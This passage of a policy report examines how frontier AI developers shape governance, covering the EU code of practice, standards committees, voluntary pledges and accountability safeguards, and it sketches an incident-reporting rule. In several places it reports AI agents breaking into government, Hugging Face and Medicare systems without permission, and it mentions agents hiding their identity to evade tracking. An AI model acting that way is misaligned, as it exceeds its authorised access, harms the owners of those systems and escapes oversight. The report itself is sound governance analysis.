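Companies got what they wanted on the first two subjects. On the third subject, the final code was firmer than the group's description of the third draft. Under that code, developers of the most advanced models must also have independent outsiders evaluate those models, a requirement the industry had resisted. A developer can skip the evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

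This is better evidence than most by Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The lobbying papers show what the companies wanted, and the drafters changed the text in that direction soon afterwards, but the papers do not show why. Google, Microsoft and Meta argued that parts of the second draft went beyond what the AI Act allowed, and the drafters may have accepted some of these arguments because they thought them legally correct. The American government was also pressing the EU. In February 2025, between the second and third drafts, Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could kill the technology, and President Trump threatened tariffs over European fines on American technology companies.

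Corporate Europe Observatory looked for places where the code had become weaker, as Lall did with the Basel rules, so its report is less useful for judging how often companies lost.

The code is voluntary, so developers could refuse to sign it, an advantage that the consultation rules do not reveal. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if the companies did not sign, and expected its drafters to concede just enough to win their signatures. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, as saying when the code came out that it was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs".

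An international body could have the same problem if its rules applied only to developers that signed them. A company without a vote could still ask for a weaker incident rule as a condition of signing.

### Signatures and enforcement

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* currently lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese developer is on the list. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went far beyond the AI Act.

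Meta refused to sign the code but is still bound by the Act. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies, while a signatory can point to the code and expect less paperwork. But Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, a law firm's summary, warns that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories also have a continuing role through a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently.

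The Commission could not enforce these parts of the Act for the first year. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

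These powers are much stronger than those in any other set of AI rules in this section, but the Commission has few people to use them. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, describes the supervision before then as very cooperative (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a developer under these powers.

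The code includes the kind of incident-reporting rule an international body might adopt. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns of the incident and of its model's likely part in it. These deadlines are shorter than the time OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, but they did not cover the German wiki incident.

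The code also did not ensure that European lawmakers heard promptly about the Hugging Face break-in in July. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The AI Office has since opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for public complaints, so it no longer has to rely entirely on developers to report themselves. Three research and advocacy groups wrote to EU leaders in November that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself.

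### Committees that write technical standards

A joint committee of two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Once the EU has formally recognised one of these standards, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers.

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because national standards bodies choose most of the experts. The figures also cover all kinds of companies, so they overstate the presence of frontier developers. Like the counts of industry delegates in food and shipping, they don't measure how much influence each group had.

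Company experts can draft these standards, but the national standards bodies vote on them. Companies could once also vote at ETSI, the EU's telecommunications standards institute, on standards that the Commission requested to support EU law. In 2022, EU lawmakers reserved the main decisions on such standards for national bodies, partly because they worried about the influence of foreign multinationals. The change closely resembles the drug council's decision to give regulators the final say. Companies still have influence, since a multinational can join the national committees of several countries and help to shape each one's position.

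Trade unions and consumer groups can attend, comment and receive EU money to take part, but they have no vote. Time is often a bigger obstacle, because writing a standard takes years of meetings. A large company can treat those meetings as part of an engineer's job.

The work has also run late. The Commission asked for the standards by the end of April 2025, but the first, on quality management, didn't go out for public comment until that October. The two organisations then let small groups finish the delayed drafts and allowed some standards to skip a final vote. The EU has since postponed the rules that depend on the standards. High-risk systems sold on their own now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, sixteen months later than lawmakers planned, and those built into other regulated products have until August 2028.

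Companies that wanted more time benefited from the delay, though there is little evidence that they caused it. The subject was new, and the experts had to agree on ten or so standards at once. Still, if an international body made a treaty duty depend on an unfinished standard, everyone on the drafting committee would have a way to postpone the duty.

The international ISO and IEC committee on AI standards works in a similar way. Each country has one vote, and companies send experts through their national delegations. No comparable count of these corporate experts seems to be available. A standard normally needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. The committee's best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage AI. An auditor can certify a company against it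 and later withdraw the certificate, but the certificate covers the company's management process, not the safety of a particular model.

Developers are also helping to decide how auditors will check compliance. OpenAI helped to found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into practical criteria for assessors. These criteria could determine whether a company passes. For example, a company that doesn't follow its own incident-reporting procedure could still meet an incident-reporting standard if assessors have to check only the written procedure and not the company's logs.

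### Promises made in Seoul and Hiroshima

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to the British and South Korean governments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework that sets thresholds for severe risks and explains what the company will do if a model comes close to them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

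This is a strong promise, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them. By late 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Lily Stelling and colleagues scored these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best parts of all twelve would have scored 52%, so the criteria included a good deal that no developer yet did. The scores cover only what the companies had written, not whether they followed it.

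In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaching the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing detailed safety information. Google said it was meeting its commitments. No official had the job of deciding who was right, and the only consequence was bad publicity.

The commitments had more effect through laws that came later. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The EU's code calls for a similar document. Governments made the practice binding after companies had shown it was workable, which is a benefit of involving companies early. The drawback is that SB 53 and the EU's code leave companies considerable freedom to set their own thresholds, as the Seoul text did.

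The G7's Hiroshima process began in 2023 with a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD then wrote a questionnaire about how companies apply the code, and twenty organisations in ten countries tested a draft. About twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published their answers in spring 2025. The questionnaire makes it easier to compare how companies say they handle incidents. But the OECD does not audit the answers, and a company that leaves out an embarrassing incident faces no penalty under the framework.

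### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, relies on companies to check themselves. The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company (reports call it xAI or SpaceX). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

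1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and tries to prevent them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The government may eventually turn the measures into law, but for now the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

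At first the Accord had no dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines that it had agreed with the companies, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

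The auditors have no set date by which to finish, so a company could meet the deadline by hiring one in December, before any audit is finished. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but reports that the consequences of missing one are unknown.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the Accord as a step towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions open. Companies can set up such controls faster than Congress can pass a law. The third layer improves on relying only on a company's own tests, because an outsider may notice what staff have missed. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. According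 to Görgen, researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed.

Transluce could publish what it found, but an auditor under the Accord reports to the company's board. The board can act on a bad report, up to dismissing the chief executive. Shareholders can also sue directors who ignore serious warnings. After the 737 MAX crashes, a Delaware court let shareholders sue Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle. But the money went to Boeing, because shareholders in such cases sue on the company's behalf. People whose servers an AI agent had broken into would have no comparable claim under the Accord, and none of its four layers requires the company to tell them.

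Existing law still applies, independently of the Accord's own mechanisms. A legal advocacy group has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law over the Hugging Face break-in, and the Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice.

Earlier promises to the White House give some idea of how well companies may keep these. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored sixteen signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%. Some companies may have protected their weights well and said nothing about it, so the scores measure openness better than security. Outsiders could have the same trouble judging compliance with the Accord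 if the auditors' reports stay private.

### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles invited leading figures in AI to Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, then ran confidential talks. On 4 December the foundation published ten principles at Buckingham Palace. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reported that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others had helped to develop the principles.

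Under the Dumfries House Principles, for example, developers must make AI "safe, honest and transparent by design" and people must stay in control of it, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The principles are too general to settle what counts as an incident or when a company must report one. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. It describes the companies as contributors, while LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls them signatories. The difference matters little in practice because no one has the job of checking whether the companies comply.

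Because the talks were confidential, outsiders cannot tell what the companies changed. The principles might still influence the global agreement on AI that Britain's prime minister wants G20 leaders to ratify in Manchester in November 2027, since diplomats could start with wording that the companies have already accepted.

### Seven cases and no vote

The table compares the developers' role with the force of the rules.

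| Rules | Developers' seat | What is binding | Who can impose a consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Consulted, with separate workshops | The AI Act; the code is voluntary | The Commission, through fines and limits on market access |
| CEN-CENELEC standards | Staff help to draft; national bodies vote | The AI Act; the standards are voluntary | Regulators, once the high-risk rules apply |
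| ISO/IEC standards | Staff help to draft; national bodies vote | Nothing, unless a law or contract adopts them | Auditors can withdraw a certificate |
| Seoul commitments | Sign, and set their own thresholds | Nothing, though later laws copied parts | Nobody under the commitments |
| Hiroshima reporting | Helped to test the questionnaire; write their own answers | Nothing | Nobody under the framework |
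| White House Accord | Sign, and will set standards together | Nothing in the Accord itself | Each company's board |
| Dumfries House Principles | Took part in confidential talks | Nothing | Nobody |

Developers contributed in all seven cases, but they never voted alongside governments on the final text. The cases therefore provide no direct evidence of what effect a vote would have. They do show that a developer can gain considerable influence without a vote, through drafting, private meetings or the threat not to sign.

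Public authorities can punish a developer only where a law backs the rules. A larger role for companies did not bring stronger obligations, and if anything, companies had the most control where the obligations were weakest, as with the Seoul thresholds and the Accord's audits. This does not prove that their control weakened the rules, because governments' positions also differed. The EU had already passed a law when it began work on its code, while the Trump administration opposed new AI regulation and wanted companies to police themselves.

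Penalties alone don't explain which agreements companies sign. Meta signed the Seoul commitments and the Accord, which have no penalties, and refused the EU's code. But it also stayed out of the Paris Declaration, which has no penalties either. Google signed the code but not the declaration, the opposite of what we would expect if companies simply avoided penalties.

These seven cases are a small sample, and they are not independent, because the same few American companies appear in most of them and later texts borrow from earlier ones. Evidence that companies weakened a text is even more limited. It comes mainly from the EU's code, the only one of the seven for which both successive drafts and the companies' private requests have become public.

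## Ways to seat developers and keep them accountable

Outsiders learned what Google and Microsoft had asked for in the EU's code of practice only because campaigners obtained confidential papers. A body that gave developers a defined role could put such requests on the record from the start. *Tech at the Table*, a September 2026 paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, looks for a way for companies to supply the knowledge governance needs without letting economic power determine who gets access or influence.

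In the paper's survey of 32 private-sector actors, a plurality, which can be less than half, favoured stronger mandatory accountability. The paper cautions that this sample cannot establish what the private sector as a whole thinks. It suggests only reconsidering the assumption that businesses uniformly oppose such rules. Frontier developers might also answer differently from a small firm that expects the duties to fall mostly on OpenAI. An earlier paper from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, called the idea of a unified private sector a flawed premise.

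*Tech at the Table* proposes three principles. In a rule on reporting AI incidents, they might work like this:

- Role-based participation: an engineer who explains how long an investigation takes has a different role, with different rights, from a company lobbyist.
- Independently assessable reporting: somebody outside the company can compare its incident reports with its logs.
- Structural accountability: the duties and consequences are in place before an incident happens, so they do not depend on the company's goodwill afterwards.

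How much power a developer should have at each stage depends on safeguards more specific than these principles. Each safeguard limits one kind of influence and has a drawback.

### Drafting without deciding

The body could let developers help write rules but let only governments vote on them, as the International Council for Harmonisation does with drug companies. Developers could not then help a minority of states outvote the rest. But they could still suggest wording that suits them, and governments might adopt a clause without noticing what it left out.

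The main drawback comes late in the process. If a delegate changes the definition of "access" at the final meeting, the engineers who could explain the effect may not be there. The body could ask them for a written opinion on any late change and publish that opinion before the vote.

Recusal limits developers' influence after a rule is in force. Anyone who works for a developer, owns its shares or recently left it would take no part in a panel's findings about its models. The panel would also have to exclude rival developers' staff, though it could question them as witnesses. Many of the academics who could replace these experts rely on the same companies for money or computing power.

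### Money and careers

A company that funds a body voluntarily can threaten to stop. The Council on Foreign Relations article on designing an AI regulator compares this with the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers paid the credit rating agencies that rated their securities. It recommends that AI companies not fund the writing of standards. They would instead fund shared testing tools, under multiyear agreements that also guarantee access to their models, including unreleased ones.

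A levy would still use industry money, but companies would have to pay it. In the United States, Congress has required listed companies since 2002 to pay fees that support the bodies that oversee auditors and write accounting standards. Suppose six developers each contribute $20 million a year to an AI body's $120 million budget. One dissatisfied company could legally cut that budget by a sixth if payment were voluntary, but not under a levy.

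An international body cannot tax companies, so governments would have to collect the money. If five of the six developers were American, $100 million of the budget would pass through the US government, which would gain the leverage the companies had lost. The body could protect itself by keeping a year's spending in reserve. It should also set its budget first and then divide the bill among the developers. If it took a share of their revenue instead, it would have more money whenever the industry grew, which would give it a reason to avoid rules that slowed growth.

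Waiting periods limit the influence developers can gain when people move between industry and the body. They should cover people who join the body as well as those who leave, because the study of Basel Committee votes found that regulators who had worked at large banks were more likely to side with those banks. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball suggests that a regulator's staff might have to sell their shares in AI companies, that recent industry employees could be barred from its board, and that the law could cap the proportion of staff with industry experience.

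A waiting period would reduce the body's expertise, because an engineer who waits two years between OpenAI and the body will have missed several generations of models. The body could let recent employees design tests but make them wait before judging a company, and it could pay its own staff during the waiting period after they leave. The Council on Foreign Relations article also recommends stable careers and scholarships in return for service, so that testers do not treat the job as a step towards working for a developer.

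Staff rules achieve little if politicians can appoint anyone they like to lead the body. Jacobin's *Donald Trump Is Kneecapping Corporate Oversight* (2026) reports that one new appointee to the board that oversees American auditors had been a senior partner at a firm he would monitor.

### Comments that get an answer

According to the Global Network Initiative, discussion groups at an event in Geneva agreed that international AI forums fail to show how comments affect outcomes. A body could fix this by publishing each requested change, who requested it, and why the body accepted or rejected it. Everyone could then see when two companies had sent identical wording.

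This would make private requests to the drafters harder to hide, but it would not cover a developer's conversations with its home government. It would also take time. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment on the EU's code, so officials would have to group similar comments and answer them together. If a company refused to publish evidence because it contained trade secrets, an independent tester could examine the evidence and publish a summary of how well it supported the request.

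### Auditors chosen by lot

Outside auditors can check what a company reports, but the company often chooses and pays them. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) summarises a study in which the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested an alternative with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the factories selected and paid systematically under-reported pollution. The researchers then assigned other auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored them more closely. Those auditors reported more accurately, and the factories reduced their pollution.

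The experiment is strong evidence that the usual arrangement corrupts audits. It does not show that random assignment alone would fix them, since the researchers also changed how auditors were paid and monitored. Pollution is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, because a second laboratory can take another sample from a chimney, while two competent testers may disagree about what an AI agent would do in a new situation.

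In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, and Connecticut created a pilot audit programme. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a demanding audit, in which the auditor would have secure access to non-public information and would check both the developer's claims and its practices. The paper defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited system audit to continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the developer. An annual visit might be enough to notice that a developer has no incident policy, but continuous checking would have a better chance of finding incidents that the developer had not reported.

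The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse, paid for by industry fees, that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Joining would be voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide might stay out. An international body would need to make the scheme compulsory.

Choosing by lot also requires enough qualified auditors. If there are only three, each will know it will soon audit the same developer again, and may want consulting work from it in the meantime. The body could forbid such work, but some of the few qualified firms might then choose consulting over auditing. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a pooled fund with published criteria for assessors, such as having good security and experience attacking models to find their weaknesses.

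### Paying for an opponent

The safeguards so far restrain developers or the people who check them. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed adding a third party to the negotiations. They thought that regulators and companies often get better results by cooperating, but that the same closeness makes capture easier. Under their proposal, which they called tripartism, a public-interest group would have three rights:

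1. It could see all the information that the regulator has.
2. It could sit at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate.
3. It could take legal action against the company if the regulator did not.

A developer that won over the officials would still face a group that knew the facts and could bring the case itself. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for this group's place, to reduce the risk that it would be captured too.

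Tripartism would also bring in someone informed enough to challenge developers, which the advice model needed most. A charity's right to information therefore matters more than its seat, because a charity that attended every meeting but never saw a log would add little on technical questions.

An association of computer emergency response teams, which help organisations deal with hacking, could take this role for the incident rule. It would know what victims need from a report, though it might care less about the privacy of the people in the victims' records. Other groups could represent those people. Austin argues that any system for governing AI must be representative, and cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. The engineers and the response teams might not represent that majority.

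Groups like these need money to do the job. The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends reserving seats for public-interest organisations and allied governments, with protected funding for assessments of matters such as privacy. An Indian research centre and the Global Network Initiative (CCG and GNI, 2026) asked the UN's AI dialogue to fund work with governments and civic groups in developing countries. Part of the levy could pay for this through multi-year grants, so that the body could not cut off a group for criticising it.

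The drawback is a greater risk of leaks and deadlock. Someone who sees how an AI agent broke into a server could help others repeat the attack, so the group would have to read sensitive logs under secure conditions. It might also oppose every compromise to please its supporters, so it should be able to appeal weak decisions but not veto them.

### Standard-setters and licensed regulators

Tripartism assumes there is a public regulator worth watching. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) doubts that the United States can have an independent one. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court let the president fire a federal trade commissioner despite a law that limited such removals. Gadinis concludes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, and that an AI regulator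 would too.

He thinks companies have already built much of what is needed. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. He thinks they still need a written standard and independent auditors to check that each company follows it. His model is accounting. In 1973 the profession's bodies set up an international standards committee in London, which remained "a club" until American regulators refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 its successor became separate from the industry. Board members worked full time, gave up their links to accounting firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they did not control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

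This is a useful precedent for an international body, because the rules spread without a treaty and without giving companies a vote. But Gadinis goes too far in saying that accounting solved "this exact problem" fifty years ago. He himself dates independence to 2001. Enron collapsed that year, after auditors it paid had approved its misleading accounts. Congress responded by creating a public overseer for auditors, because written standards and private auditors had not been enough.

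Independence from the firms did not remove political pressure either. In October 2008, European governments pressed the international board to change a rule so that banks could avoid reporting some losses, and it did so within days. ProMarket described a House proposal to abolish the American overseer and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the proposal did not become law.

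AI standards may also need to change faster than accounting standards. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) warns that having many inconsistent standards can do harm, and proposes a permanent board to keep standards up to date.

Wilf-Townsend makes a more modest case for private auditors. They cannot and should not be fully independent of government, because an important industry needs public oversight. But a multi-year contract could stop an official from firing an auditor overnight, and the auditor's findings would let the public question a minister's claims as well as a company's. An international body would already have some of this protection, since no single president could dismiss its staff. But national agencies would still do most of the enforcement, and *Slaughter* applies to the American ones.

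Ball goes further and proposes that private regulators compete. A government commission would license several, and developers could choose one or stay out. Each regulator would write its own standards and audit its members every year. In return, certified developers could not be sued for harm that other people caused by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball thinks competition would keep costs down and encourage better methods, such as automated monitoring.

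Developers might pick the most lenient regulator. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and every company that regulator had certified would then lose its protection. Suppose a lenient regulator saves a developer $10 million a year, and losing the protection would cost the developer $100 million. The developer then loses money on average only if choosing the lenient regulator raises the yearly chance of revocation by more than ten percentage points. The commission might also hesitate to act against a regulator that had certified four of the six largest developers.

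The incentive to join would be weak for many of the incidents of 2026, because Ball's protection covers misuse by customers but leaves developers liable for what their own systems do during testing or internal use. A developer worried about lawsuits over an agent like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal would gain nothing by joining. Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* favours giving the private regulators less freedom. Accredited testers would still compete for work, but would apply risk thresholds set by Congress or through rulemaking and report to the government's testing centre.

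Ball sees no path to global AI governance at present, but he points out that private organisations operate across borders more easily than governments do. The same auditor could therefore check a developer for several countries, though those countries would have to agree on what to check.

### A 72-hour rule from proposal to appeal

Suppose an international body of states adopts most of these safeguards and drafts the following rule. A developer must notify the victim and an official contact in the victim's country within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe its AI agent entered a protected system without permission. The rule covers testing and internal use, and applies even if the agent took no data.

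| Step | Who acts | How a developer could weaken the rule | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A state or public-interest group asks for a rule | Ask for a long study of definitions first | If the drafters miss their deadline, states vote on the staff's text |
| Draft | Officials, public testers, developers' engineers and victims' representatives | Start the clock only when the company has "confirmed" the break-in | Publish rival wordings with reasons |
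| Comment | Anyone may comment; the body's staff reply | Lobby its home government in private | Delegations disclose their members' employers and meetings with companies |
| Adoption | States vote | Persuade its home state to opt out | The developer's own contract with the body still applies |
| National law | Parliaments and regulators | Seek exemptions | The body reviews each country's law |
| Report | The developer | Avoid looking for break-ins | A monitoring standard; victims can report too |
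| Check | An auditor chosen by lot | Delete logs or restrict access | A duty to keep logs and hand them over |
| Finding | A panel without developers' staff | Dispute what "protected" means | Published interpretations |
| Appeal | An independent tribunal | Delay the penalty for years | Fixed time limits; the duty to report continues |

One danger is that developers could delay a rule before it takes effect. A 2022 American law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). A developer could cause a similar delay to an AI rule without openly opposing it, by raising reasonable questions about the definition that the drafters would have to answer before the rule took effect.

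When the notice period starts could matter more than how long it is. Suppose an agent enters a Kenyan hospital's server on 1 March, an engineer sees its commands in the logs on 2 March, and the company finishes its investigation on 22 March. With a 72-hour deadline, the hospital hears by 5 March if the clock starts at "reasonable grounds", but may not hear until 25 March if it starts at "confirmed".

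A developer could fairly object to starting the reporting clock even earlier, at the first automatic alarm. If its monitors raised 1,000 alarms a year and only 20 were real break-ins, officials would receive 50 reports for every real break-in. The drafters need the company's figures to decide sensibly when the clock should start, and a public tester to check those figures.

After the vote, the rule still needs the backing of national law. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting and independent verification among the gaps in British regulation. Britain would probably need new legislation as a result, and developers could lobby members of parliament over every clause.

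A company can also comply badly by not looking for break-ins by its agents, since it has no grounds to believe that one happened if it never noticed it. Victims could help to reveal the break-ins that a company missed if they knew whose agent had entered their systems. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, recommends a registration and identification system for autonomous agents. An agent that hid its identity would evade such a system, but many others would be traceable.

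Existing rules are weak on independent checks. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company informed the European Commission's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. But European rules did not require an outside investigation, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes, and the investigations that followed were voluntary and limited.

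An auditor who arrives months later also depends on what the company has kept. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight starts too late without independent verification and records made at the time. The rule should therefore require developers to preserve their logs from the first alarm, before anyone knows whether the incident is serious.

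Suppose the auditor finds that the company told the Kenyan hospital on 25 March. The panel finds a breach and publishes its decision, and Kenya bars the model from public contracts for six months. The company appeals, arguing that its engineer saw only an unexplained command on 2 March, which did not amount to reasonable grounds. The tribunal can ask the engineer what the logs showed that morning, and the response teams' association can question the answer. If the panel had cleared the company, the association could have appealed.

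The tribunal's time limit also needs a default. If the tribunal misses its deadline, the panel's finding should stand until the tribunal overturns it. Otherwise, a company with enough lawyers could win by filing more documents than the tribunal could read in time. The Institute for Security and Technology found a default that favors the developer in OpenAI's June proposal for testing models before release, which would let a developer go ahead if the government's testers did not finish in time.
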